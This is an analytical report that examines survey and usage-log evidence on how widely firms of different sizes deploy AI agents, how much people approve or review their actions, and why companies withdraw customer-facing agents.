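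AI adoption figures can differ more between surveys than between firm sizes within a survey. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports on a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 54% of firms used AI and 94% of respondents were small or medium-sized. Three months later, the ONS found that 49% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. Comparing the two figures would make small firms appear to be ahead of large ones.

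### Leaving out firms with fewer than 100 employees

VentureBeat surveyed only firms with at least 100 employees, and Gartner surveyed only firms with at least 250. Allen gives the distribution of US firms and jobs by firm size, which shows how much these cut-offs exclude.

| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% |
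| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% |

Surveys that only include firms with at least 100 employees leave out about 98% of firms and a third of jobs, and a minimum of 250 employees leaves out 99% of firms and 44% of jobs. Even the "smaller" firms in VentureBeat's comparison, with 100 to 2,499 employees, would be among the largest 2.4% of employers in the US.

Such a sample can be adequate for studying large employers, but it can't support a claim about companies in general. In June, 34% of VentureBeat's respondents allowed some releases without human review. Even if that figure were accurate for US firms with 100 or more employees, the share among all firms could range from about 1%, if no smaller firm allowed such releases, to 98%, if they all did.

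Extending the trend among larger firms to smaller ones isn't safe either. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a J-shaped relation between firm size and AI adoption, and Allen notes that the smallest firms use AI more than their size alone would predict. One reason may be that young firms use AI more actively and are more likely to be small.

### When "yes" describes one department

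A large firm can answer yes to a survey because of a single team. Singla and colleagues reported that most respondents whose organisations were scaling agents in 2025 were doing so in only one or two functions. In 2026, no more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any single function. Scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. In service operations, the function closest to customer service, the figure was 9% or less. The 40% for large organisations therefore doesn't show how many have agents that talk to customers.

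Allen points out that large firms are more likely to clear the bar for a yes simply because they have more employees and operations. A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a large firm has twice as many departments as a small one, and each department is equally likely to scale an agent, independently of the others. If 22% of small firms have at least one such department, the share of large firms with at least one is

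1 − (1 − 0.22)² = 39%.

That is almost exactly McKinsey's 40%, and it assumes that a department at a large firm is no more likely to adopt agents than its counterpart at a small one. The match is partly luck, because the same formula would have predicted 38% for large organisations in 2025, when the actual figure was 27%. Departments in one company also share budgets and managers, so their decisions aren't independent. Large organisations didn't add many departments in a year, so the rise from 27% to 40% must have some other cause.

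Among firms that use AI, small ones report heavier use than large ones. The ONS found that 17% of AI-using firms with fewer than 10 employees used AI extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Counting firms that don't use AI, that works out to about 5% of the smallest firms and 4% of the largest. Large firms were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI, so their 9% may be too low. In DSIT's 2025 survey, an average of 38% of staff used AI at AI-using firms with five to nine employees, compared with 20% at large ones.

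### Agents per firm

Censuswide surveyed 1,501 IT decision-makers in the US, the UK and Brazil for Jitterbit, which sells software for connecting business systems and building agents. The resulting *2026 Jitterbit AI Automation Benchmark Report* reports an average of 28 deployed agents per firm, expected to reach 40 within a year (Jitterbit, 2026). At the largest enterprises, the average was 49, expected to reach 72, according to *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* (Wolff, 2026).

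These numbers come from a vendor's survey and cover only firms that already use AI. A few firms with hundreds of agents can also raise the average, and companies may count agents differently. A firm that lists every automated email sorter could report more agents than one whose single agent answers all its customers. The figures are consistent with large firms having more agents, but they don't show how many a typical firm has.

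### Why large firms might adopt agents sooner

The explanation with the most direct support is that larger firms have more specialist staff. In the ONS survey, the share of firms recruiting people with AI skills rose from about 2% among the smallest to 10% among those with 250 or more employees. DSIT found that, among firms using or planning to use AI, 39% of large firms intended to build bespoke systems within a year, compared with 22% of firms of all sizes. These are correlations, and a firm may hire AI specialists because it has already decided to adopt agents. In the ONS survey, firms with 100 to 249 employees, not the smallest firms, most often reported a lack of expertise, at around 18%, perhaps because they had tried something ambitious enough to need it.

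The evidence on how AI budgets and costs differ by firm size is mixed. In the DSIT survey, large firms were more likely than the smallest to expect their AI budgets to grow (82% against 58%). But the ONS found that cost had held back only 7% to 14% of firms in any size band, and Tinkoff and colleagues found that about one organisation in five limited its AI use because of operating costs, with little difference by size. Among firms that told DSIT cost was a barrier, large ones were more likely to call it significant (90% against 72% of the smallest), perhaps because they were attempting more expensive projects.

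Conversation volume is a plausible reason why adoption of customer-facing agents would vary with firm size, because much of the set-up cost is the same however many customers use the agent. If a retailer spends $50,000 to set up an agent and saves $2 per conversation, it breaks even after 25,000 conversations. That takes three months at 100,000 conversations a year and five years at 5,000. None of these surveys records the number of conversations, so their data can't be used to test this explanation. Cheap ready-made agents would weaken the explanation, since a small retailer that pays a monthly fee may have little set-up cost to recover.

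### Why small firms might review agents less

The surveys don't confirm that small firms lack the staff to review an agent's work, and DSIT's finding that the smallest firms check AI outputs as often as large ones suggests otherwise. It sounds likely that a firm with six staff may have nobody free to approve refunds or read finished conversations. But the same shortage could also lead the firm to postpone using an agent, or its owner might check every refund because the owner pays for each one.

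There is better evidence that small firms adopt AI informally. In DSIT's interviews, very small and small businesses commonly described trial and error, while mid-sized and large ones more often calculated a return on investment first. One very small business called its approach "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". Few businesses of any size had a set procedure for checking outputs, and most left it to whoever had used the tool. That works for a blog post, but it is unclear who would check the output of an agent that deals with customers directly, since no employee is using the tool.

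Ready-made products could reduce human review less obviously. Of the 59 agent users in DSIT's sample, 65% had bought external or ready-to-use systems and 12% had developed their own. When a shop buys an agent as a service, the vendor may decide when to change the underlying language model, and the shop may keep the product's default refund limit. The agent would then act without review by the shop's staff, even though the shop never chose that arrangement. No survey has measured how often this happens. Large firms also buy ready-made systems, but they are more likely to have staff who can test an update before customers see it.

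## Surveys and interviews on what agents may do alone

Surveys of current practice mostly show that people still check much of what AI agents do, but the figures depend heavily on the question. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), a survey of 60 large US firms, no company fully allowed agents to act autonomously. In a survey for the cloud consultancy Caylent, 98% of company leaders said they would let agents change live systems autonomously under specific conditions, according to Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production*. These results are compatible because PYMNTS asked what firms allow, while Caylent asked what leaders would accept.

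Other surveys asked about different things. Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* and Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) mainly cover current practice. Gartner combined practice and plans in one figure, while Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) includes a four-year forecast. Lichtenberg's *HBR* (2025), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, reports on a survey about trust by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Figures are comparable only between surveys that asked about the same thing, and even those surveys used different samples.

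| Group | What the survey asked | Sample | Source and sponsor | Survey date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | What access agents have | 60 technology executives at US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue | PYMNTS | May 2026 | 90% of retailers allow look-up only; no firm fully allows autonomous action |
| Current practice | Whether respondents let agents complete tasks without intervening | 1,100 developers and other professionals | Stack Overflow | April 2026 | 60% never or rarely |
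| Current practice | Whether agents are supervised, fully autonomous or a mix | 919 leaders responsible for agents | Dynatrace | 2026 edition | 13% only fully autonomous; 64% a mix |
| Current practice | What share of agents' decisions a person verifies | The same 919 leaders | Dynatrace | 2026 edition | 69% |
| Current practice | Whether agents run autonomously in live systems | 200 US and Canadian leaders already exploring agents | Campus Technology; Caylent | Not stated | 59.5% |
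| Practice and plans | Whether the firm is considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 360 IT application leaders at firms with at least 250 employees | Gartner | May–June 2025 | 15% |
| Plans | Whether most agents will be "generally autonomous" within four years | 501 US leaders at firms at least piloting agents | Deloitte | April–June 2026 | 61% |
| Trust | How far leaders trust agents | 603 business and technology leaders | Lichtenberg; Workato and AWS | July 2025 | 6% fully trust them with core processes |
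| Hypothetical willingness | Whether leaders would let agents change live systems under some conditions | The same 200 leaders as above | Campus Technology; Caylent | Not stated | 98% |

Several survey sponsors sell products that address the problems their surveys found. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, concludes that companies need better monitoring to trust their agents. Workato sells automation software, and Caylent is an AWS partner. These interests probably influence which questions the sponsors ask and which answers they put in the headline.

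### Current practice

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, described each possible answer in a sentence, so its survey results are easier to interpret than most. Of the respondents, 36% said they never let agents complete tasks without intervention and review everything before the agent changes or opens a file. Another 24% rarely let agents work without intervention, 19% allow it for simple tasks, and 15% also allow it for complex tasks but watch closely. The remaining 6% let agents work alone for long periods. The article's text gives a combined 63% for "never" and "rarely", but the published figures add up to 60%.

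Respondents to Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026) described their own work. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, took the survey to show that most organisations limit their agents' autonomy. But a programmer who reviews every line of code may work for a retailer whose refund agent pays customers without approval, and the survey would record only the programmer's habit. The sample was also self-selected, since Stack Overflow openly invited readers of its blog to respond.

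"Rarely" can also mean different things to different people. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the software company JetBrains describes asking over 15,000 professional developers what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month was fully generated by agents. Asking for a percentage over a fixed period leaves less to interpretation, although a developer may still review code that an agent wrote entirely.

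Dynatrace's 13% looks low because it counts only firms that rely exclusively on fully autonomous agents. Another 64% combine autonomous and supervised agents, so 77% use at least some autonomous agents.

The 69% figure for agents' decisions that a person verifies is presumably an average of respondents' estimates, so it could be far from the share of all decisions that people verify. Suppose one firm's agents make 1,000 decisions a month and employees verify every one, while another firm's agents make a million and nobody verifies any. The average across the two firms is 50%, but people verify only 0.1% of the decisions. "Verified" could also mean approved beforehand or checked afterwards. Respondents may not have clearly distinguished the two, since 45% said a barrier was the difficulty of defining when agents may act alone.

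PYMNTS reported the strictest limits. All the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms restrict agents to looking things up. Only 5% of retailers let agents carry out actions, always with human approval, and 15% of construction firms give agents no access at all. Every published percentage for these groups is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 firms in each, so the 5% of retailers would be a single company. None of the firms fully allows autonomous action, but even if they were a random sample of 60, the true share could be as high as about 5%.

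Some executives may have been stating the policy they would apply to an agent they don't yet have, rather than describing current practice. PYMNTS reports in one place that firms limit agents to look-up access, but in another that wholesalers "would grant" only that.

Restricting an agent to looking up information prevents it from taking wrong actions, but it can still give wrong answers. For example, an agent that can only read orders may tell a customer that the returns period has expired when it hasn't, and the customer may give up on a valid refund.

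Caylent's 59.5% and PYMNTS's findings could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict because both describe current practice at substantial companies. Caylent surveyed only leaders who were already exploring agents in software engineering or cloud operations, and its figure includes 36% whose agents operate "within defined guardrails". A retailer's head of engineering could truthfully tell Caylent that the firm runs autonomous agents, while a colleague thinking of customer service could tell PYMNTS that agents only look things up.

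### Plans and forecasts

Most of the difference between Gartner's 15% and Deloitte's 61%, which are a year apart, could come from their definitions rather than from a rapid shift towards autonomy. Gartner's fully autonomous agents need no human oversight, whereas Deloitte's "generally autonomous" agents are overseen by humans. If a refund agent pays customers without approval and an employee reads a sample of its conversations each week, it fits Deloitte's definition but probably not Gartner's.

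The samples differ too. Every firm in Deloitte's survey was at least piloting agents, while 75% of Gartner's respondents were piloting, deploying or had deployed some form of agent. If all the firms in Gartner's 15% were in that group, they would make up 20% of it, which is a closer comparison with Deloitte's sample. The 15% also includes firms that were only considering fully autonomous agents, so it is an upper limit on the share that had deployed them by mid-2025.

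Deloitte's respondents were also forecasting four years ahead, and their current readiness gives reason to doubt the forecast. In the same survey, 70% did not feel they could trust and govern agents, and only 21% considered their business processes ready for them. Executives may still be right that these problems will be solved by 2030, but their forecast doesn't measure how many firms have removed human approval in 2026.

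Dynatrace's respondents expect people to keep a large role in the long term. They foresee a 60/40 human-in-the-loop balance for business applications, presumably 60% human, and an even split for customer support. That is compatible with Deloitte's result, because an agent can be generally autonomous while people handle or check half of the work. Similarly, wholesalers in the PYMNTS survey had the most uniform restrictions but were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their five-year goal.

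### Trust and hypothetical willingness

In the Harvard survey, 6% of respondents fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or noncore processes. The 6% is not the share of companies that let agents act alone. Small refunds, for example, are a routine task at many retailers, so a manager in the 43% might well let an agent pay them without approval.

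Some firms also deploy agents they don't fully trust. Lichtenberg reports that 9% of organisations in the survey had fully deployed agentic AI. Since only 6% fully trusted agents with core processes, at least 3% had fully deployed agentic AI without that trust. Firms can limit what the agent may do, or accept some errors because the savings outweigh them.

Gartner asked a narrower question about trust, and only 19% of respondents had high or complete trust in their vendor's ability to protect against hallucinations, the invented answers that language models sometimes give. This result is more relevant to customer service than trust in "core processes" is, but it measures opinions of vendors and is weak evidence of how closely firms themselves check the answers.

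The Caylent survey offers the cleanest demonstration of how wording changes the result, because the same 200 people answered several questions about autonomy:

- 98% would let agents make changes to live systems autonomously under specific conditions.
- 59.5% said they already ran agents autonomously in live systems.
- 8.5% preferred an agent to resolve an incident entirely alone, with people reviewing it afterwards.

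The 98% is so high because respondents could say no only by rejecting every possible safeguard, and only four did. A leader who would accept autonomous changes only to a test page, with an instant way to undo them, counts the same as one who would accept almost anything. When VentureBeat asked in June about releases that firms already allowed, 34% said yes. Differences between samples can't explain this range.

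Respondents were more cautious on the incident question, which described a concrete situation. The most popular answer Campus Technology reports, at 30.5%, was for the agent to detect the problem and alert a person, who decides what to do. Another 23.5% wanted the agent to attempt a repair that a person could override. At least 102 of the 200 respondents therefore ran agents autonomously but did not want them to close incidents alone. A company deciding what its refund agent may do can learn more from answers to specific questions like this than from a general willingness to allow autonomy.

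### Answers by firm size

None of these organisations' published summaries breaks down the answers on autonomy by firm size. PYMNTS surveyed only firms with at least $1 billion in revenue, so the strict limits it found show that some very large companies are cautious, but there is no group of small firms to compare them with. McKinsey's finding that 40% of large organisations are scaling agents is consistent with this caution, because a company can scale an agent that is only allowed to look things up.

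*How engineers use AI agents today*, a survey by the software vendor Temporal, is the closest thing to a comparison by company size. At companies with more than 5,000 employees, 18.5% of respondents said that turning a working AI-generated prototype into production-ready code took months, compared with 5.5% at other companies. Most respondents at the largest companies still reported speeds typical of startups. Human review could account for some of the slow cases, but so could older software, security rules or larger projects. These figures cover only the time before release, not what an agent may do once it is live.

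### *Measuring Agents in Production*

Pan and colleagues asked engineers about particular agents, which is less vague than asking executives about a whole company. In their best-known result, 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run at most four. This result is based on 60 agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points for the 68% figure.

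A ten-step limit would never stop a refund agent from paying a customer, because that takes only about five steps. The number of steps also doesn't show whether a person must act before the payment, which is what matters for the customer.

Respondents reported how many steps an agent could run "until user input is required". In customer service, the user who intervenes may be the customer rather than an employee. A chatbot that looks up an order, replies and waits for the customer's next message would then count as running four steps or fewer, even if no employee ever sees the conversation.

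The same caution applies to the finding that 74% rely on human evaluation. Respondents could select any number of methods that gave them confidence in their agent's output. The human methods included expert review, feedback from a range of reviewers, and "red teaming", in which testers try to make the system fail. Some of these happen before release, and others cover only a sample of outputs. The paper's abstract says the 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents were not asked which method was primary. A language model judged outputs for 52% of respondents, and 39% combined this with human checks.

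Of 67 agents, 52% mainly served the company's own employees, 40% served external customers and the rest served other software. The external customers were often professionals. In the interviews, agents used outside the company typically assisted domain experts, who made the final check. A nurse who reviews an agent's insurance paperwork is better able to notice a mistake than a shopper who asks about a returns policy.

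In the 20 interviews, 16 teams used structured workflows, in which engineers set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and only in an isolated test environment. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, similar to the look-up limits that PYMNTS found. For external-facing agents, teams described fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps. These accounts are better evidence that employees approve agents' actions than the 68% figure is, although Pan and colleagues do not count how many teams required approval.

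Agents in research or prototyping tended to run for more steps than deployed ones. Pan and colleagues interpret this as teams deliberately reducing autonomy before deployment. That fits the interviews, but simpler agents may also be more likely to reach deployment. Following individual agents from prototype to release would show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

The sampling favours established organisations, with 15 of the 20 teams at late-stage or mature ones and five at startups. Pan and colleagues began with teams at major technology companies in their own professional network, then added others in stages to cover more industries, regions and types of company. Company policy also affected who could talk, so secretive firms are probably missing. The paper does not break down autonomy by company size, and five startups would be too few for a reliable comparison.

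The study ran from April to November 2025, with the questionnaire open from 28 July to 29 October. Ten of the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since overtaken these, so teams may let agents run longer today. The reasons they gave for limiting runs, such as the difficulty of verifying an agent's work, have probably changed more slowly than the number of steps they allow.

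### Usage records from AI providers

AI providers can count approvals and interruptions as they happen, without relying on anyone's memory or choice of words. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from late 2025 and early 2026. They cover both the company's coding agent Claude Code and agents that other businesses built on its models.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

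Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this, since users who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users also don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. They most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

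The users with 750 sessions were also unusually active. The approval data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start. Tracking the same users from their first session would show how much each person's habits changed.

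Records can also show how often people refuse a request. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests. This could mean that users approve without reading, or that most requests are fine. Suppose five of every 100 requests are harmful. A user who refuses those five and two harmless ones approves 93%, but so does a user who refuses seven at random and, on average, lets through more than four of the harmful ones. A company could tell these users apart only if it knew which requests were harmful, for instance because it had planted some.

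Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as looking up an order) by agents that other businesses built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for very simple ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step is impractical when there are many.

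These figures don't show how often people check irreversible actions, which matter most. Irreversible actions make up only 0.8% of calls, and 27% of calls had no apparent human involvement, so that 27% could include all of the irreversible actions or none of them. A count of human approvals for irreversible actions alone would be much more useful to a company setting a refund limit.

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It might, for example, mistake a customer's message for supervision. Anthropic therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound. But Anthropic can't see any later review in a customer's own systems, which would make the true figure higher.

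Programming accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in these records, and customer service for no more than a few percent. Anthropic did find that sorting customer-service requests was among the more autonomous uses of agents. Approval habits in Claude Code may not carry over to customer service, because programmers can test code before releasing it, whereas a customer reads an agent's answer immediately.

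Usage records can measure how often people approve or interrupt an agent's actions, and how this varies with experience and task difficulty. Surveys can ask about company policy and cover agents from every provider. Anthropic did not report approval rates by the size of the customer's business. Providers would supply the comparison between large and small firms that the surveys lack if they published approval rates by firm size for customer-service agents, separating payments and other consequential actions from simple look-ups.

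## Surveys of withdrawn agents and dissatisfied customers

About three-quarters of large companies with customer-facing agents have withdrawn at least one, according to a 2026 survey by Sinch, a Swedish company that sells communications infrastructure. The rate was higher, at 81%, among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. Neither figure measures the share of agents or conversations that fail. Customer surveys can pick up problems that companies never notice, but they measure dissatisfaction, which can occur even when the agent made no mistake.

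### Who answered and what Sinch asked

The survey covered 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries and six industries, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). All worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees and were responsible for their company's strategy for AI in customer communications. Most were executives or vice-presidents, and the rest were directors or managers. Sinch screened out companies that neither used AI for this purpose nor planned to. Sinch sponsored the survey, but an independent panel recruited the respondents.

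Sinch asked whether a deployed AI agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The answers below come from Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Answer | Share of companies with live agents | Share of companies with a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, because of a leak of personal or other data | 31% | 42% |
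| Yes, because of hallucination or brand risk | 22% | 30% |
| Yes, because of a lack of auditability | 16% | 22% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 4% | 5% |
| No | 24% | |
| Don't know | 2% | |

Another version of the chapter has slightly different percentages for each answer, but the "yes" answers still add up to about 74%. Although Sinch describes the 31% as a share of companies that had a rollback, it must be a share of all companies with live agents, because the answers add up to 100% only when "no" and "don't know" are included.

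Sinch uses "lack of auditability" to mean that the company couldn't diagnose what went wrong. Some of these companies may have withdrawn an agent as a precaution, without knowing of any harm to a customer.

The question covers withdrawals at any time, so a company that withdrew a chatbot for one afternoon in 2024 counts the same as one that shut down its main agent last month. It excludes withdrawals for reasons such as cost or low use, so the share of companies that have withdrawn an agent for any reason could be higher than 74%.

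Only 62% of respondents, about 1,570 people, worked at companies with a live agent. The 74% is a share of this group and equals 46% of the full sample. The press release from Sinch (2026) omits the restriction to companies with a live agent and gives 74% as the figure for "enterprises".

Other surveys have found much lower rates of withdrawal. The news agency ANI reported in *AI Rollback* (2026) that 18% of organisations in a study by the vendor CambrianEdge.ai had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives. That study covered AI of any kind, and only 69% of the businesses used AI. If the 18% is a share of all the businesses, it equals about 26% of those that used AI.

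### Companies, agents and conversations

A company with 20 agents answers yes whether it has withdrawn one of them or all 20. What share of agents a 74% rate represents therefore depends on how many each company had. With one agent per company, the share is 74%. With 13, the formula used earlier for conversations gives about 10%, and with 28, the average in Jitterbit's survey, it gives about 5%. These two estimates are too low if withdrawals cluster within companies, as they might when a company's agents share a customer database.

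The 74% is even weaker evidence of how often conversations fail, since a company may withdraw an agent after it leaks a single address in a million conversations.

Sinch itself sometimes reports a share of companies as a share of agents. Its *Investing in AI governance isn’t keeping financial services agents live* (2026) presents the 69% rate for financial companies as 69% of the industry's agents. Its *The real cost of governance failures* (2026) gives retail's 69% correctly in one place and as a share of agents in another. The publisher Stacker ran Sinch's findings as a story about 74% of customer-service chatbots going offline.

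### Industry, region and firm size

Rollback rates were 66% in technology, 69% in financial services and retail, 75% in healthcare and 85% in professional services. The overall average implies a rate of roughly 84% in telecommunications. Rates varied about as much by region, at 63% in North America, 70% in Europe, 82% in Latin America and 83% in Asia-Pacific. Regional differences could therefore explain some of the gap between industries, if one industry's respondents came mostly from regions with high rates.

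Sinch breaks the rollback rate down by industry and region but not by firm size, although the sample is large enough for a useful comparison. About 68% of respondents worked at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees and 32% at larger ones. If both groups were equally likely to have live agents, a random sample of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap in their rollback rates. The comparison would still cover only large and very large companies.

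### Why companies with mature guardrails report more rollbacks

Companies in the survey rated their own guardrails, which are controls on an agent, such as software that masks personal data or limits how often the agent may act. The ratings varied with the respondent's seniority. In healthcare, for example, 36% of top executives called their guardrails fully mature, compared with 18% of directors and managers, according to Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026).

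The 74% average includes the companies that rated their guardrails as fully mature, which had a rate of 81%. If they made up between 18% and 36% of all companies with live agents, the others had a rate of 70% to 72%, so the gap to explain is about ten points.

Sinch's explanation is **better detection**. Companies with good monitoring notice failures that others miss, so they have more reasons to withdraw an agent. A small difference in monitoring would be enough. If 81% of all companies had a failure that warranted a rollback, and those with mature guardrails noticed all of these failures, the others would only have to miss about one in eight.

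Among technical leaders, 78% reported rollbacks, compared with 69% of leaders in areas such as finance and marketing. This gap suggests that some managers don't hear about rollbacks, which is different from a company failing to notice a fault in its agent.

Using more agents would also raise the rate, because each one is another chance of a rollback. About a third more agents per company would be enough to raise it from 71% to 81%, whatever the risk per agent. Sinch found some support for this in financial services, where each step up in guardrail maturity doubled a company's likelihood of being at the most advanced level of deployment.

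Other results seem to conflict with this. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) reports that technology companies were the most likely to have live agents (69%, against 61% elsewhere) but had the lowest rollback rate. North America and Latin America had almost the same share of companies with live agents, at 64% and 63%, but their rollback rates were 19 points apart. But these comparisons are weak evidence because they count companies with at least one agent, so a company with two agents counts the same as a company with fifty.

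**Lower tolerance for faults** could produce the same pattern. Suppose a refund agent shows a customer someone else's postcode. A strict retailer withdraws the agent, while a lax one edits its instructions and leaves it running. Only the strict retailer reports a rollback, although its customers are safer. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, expressed a similar view to the trade publication CX Dive, saying the high rollback rate was almost a positive because companies want to get their agents right. To withdraw an agent quickly, a company also needs a working earlier version or enough staff to take over, and well-governed companies are more likely to have both.

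The most worrying possibility is that governance does not prevent failure. In Sinch's *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026), 75% of respondents named trust, security and compliance as an investment priority, yet rollbacks are common. A company can spend heavily on policies and still lack basic engineering. Chuck Gahun, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that some companies don't trace and log each step of an agent's work.

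However, if governance simply had no effect, companies with mature guardrails would have the same rollback rate as everyone else. Either the guardrails cause faults of their own or something else explains the extra ten points. Governance could even lower the risk per agent and still coincide with a higher rate, if companies with mature guardrails run more agents. For example, a company with 12 agents and a 10% risk per agent has a 72% chance of at least one rollback, while a company with 32 agents and half the risk per agent has an 81% chance.

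As in VentureBeat's survey, the order of events is unknown. Some companies probably built strong guardrails because a leak had forced them to withdraw an agent. Those withdrawals would make the guardrails look less effective, even though they were built afterward.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and each needs a different measurement.

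| Explanation | Test | Expected result at companies with mature guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection | Plant known faults in conversation records and see how many each company finds | They find more of them |
| More agents in use | Count rollbacks per agent for each month in live use | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Lower tolerance for faults | Compare the severity of the faults behind each rollback | They withdraw agents over smaller faults |
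| Governance that does not prevent failure | Have outsiders grade a random sample of conversations from similar agents | The share with faults is no lower |

Dates for each rollback and each new guardrail would show which came first.

Sinch could partly test the detection explanation with the answers it already has, by comparing the causes of rollbacks across levels of guardrail maturity. Companies with good monitoring should rarely withdraw an agent because they can't diagnose a fault. If they reported fewer withdrawals for that reason but more for leaks and hallucinations, the explanation would look stronger. Sinch could also compare only technical leaders within the same region, to check that the ten-point gap isn't due to differences in who answered.

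Having more agents in use seems to be the best-supported explanation so far, because a modest difference in the number of agents would be enough and Sinch found a related pattern in one industry. Better detection is also plausible.

### Sinch's reading

Sinch draws two conflicting conclusions from the 81% rollback rate. In the press release, its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, says that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less. He also says that higher rollback rates "reflect better monitoring and control, not weaker performance". The 81% is evidence that governance fails to prevent faults only if the rollback rate is a fair measure of how often agents fail, which it isn't if rollbacks mainly reflect monitoring.

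Sinch also interprets low rollback rates differently across its reports. Its global report suggests that companies with no rollbacks may lack the monitoring to see their failures. The North American edition of *The AI Production Paradox* takes the region's low rate to mean that its companies are deploying "with the most success". The European edition says that privacy rules appear to be preventing incidents, yet France, which is subject to the same EU privacy law as Germany, had a rollback rate of 90%. Any of these interpretations might be right for its own region, but Sinch gives no measurement of monitoring that would justify switching between them.

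The commercial conclusion of Sinch's *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) is that companies should pay more attention to communications infrastructure. Sinch calls satisfaction with infrastructure the best predictor of successful AI deployment, based on a correlation of 0.52. But this correlation is with respondents' confidence in their deployment, and confident respondents were no less likely to report a rollback (75%, against 74% overall). Optimistic managers may also report both high satisfaction and high confidence. North Americans were the most satisfied with their infrastructure and had the fewest rollbacks, but Europeans were the least satisfied and also had fewer rollbacks than average.

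### Customers who saw no benefit

Only 29% of consumers tell a company directly after a bad experience, according to Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025). At that rate, a company that relies on complaints would miss a fault affecting one customer about 71% of the time, and a fault affecting five customers about 18% of the time if each decides independently whether to complain. These figures assume that customers notice the fault.

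Qualtrics, which sells customer-feedback software and its own AI agents, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. That was almost four times the rate for AI use in general, which implies a general rate of about 5%.

Qualtrics calls this a "failure rate", but a lack of benefit is different from an error by the agent. The refund agent shows how the two can come apart:

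| | Customer sees a benefit | Customer sees no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent makes no error** | It correctly refunds the wrong jacket | It correctly refuses a refund on day 45 of a 30-day returns period |
| **Agent makes an error** | It refunds $60 for a $40 shirt | It refuses a valid refund |

Qualtrics counts only the right-hand column as failure, while a company auditing its agent would count the bottom row, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than one in five. The result also describes people's overall experience, so it isn't a per-conversation failure rate. Someone who had ten conversations and found one helpful would presumably report a benefit.

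Customer service is also hard to compare with other uses of AI. People usually choose to ask a chatbot for a recipe or a summary, and they can stop using it for tasks it does badly. A customer contacts a retailer because something has already gone wrong, and the retailer may offer no other quick route. Customers could therefore be disappointed more often than other users, even if the same model were equally accurate for both.

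Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports on a poll of 1,001 US adults for Parloa, which sells customer-service agents. In the poll, 25.9% chose a bot that doesn't understand them as their top customer-service complaint, ahead of long hold times at 22.8%. Misunderstanding a request is a fault in the agent, but the poll doesn't measure how often it happens, and a rare problem can still be the most annoying one.

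### Access to a person

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Of these, 87% considered it essential for companies that use generative AI in customer service to offer access to a human agent. Half also said that companies' use of AI made their interactions easier. A customer may like instant answers about delivery times but still want a person when a refund goes missing.

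The 87% figure supports offering a handoff to a person, but it doesn't show that customers want an employee to approve each refund. Many would never notice that approval, and it could make them wait longer. Offering a handoff may also make people more willing to start with the agent. Customers unwilling to engage with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

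In the same survey, only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience (Gartner, 2026). If customers behave as they say, a company's satisfaction scores could rise even though its agent hasn't improved, because disappointed customers have stopped using it.

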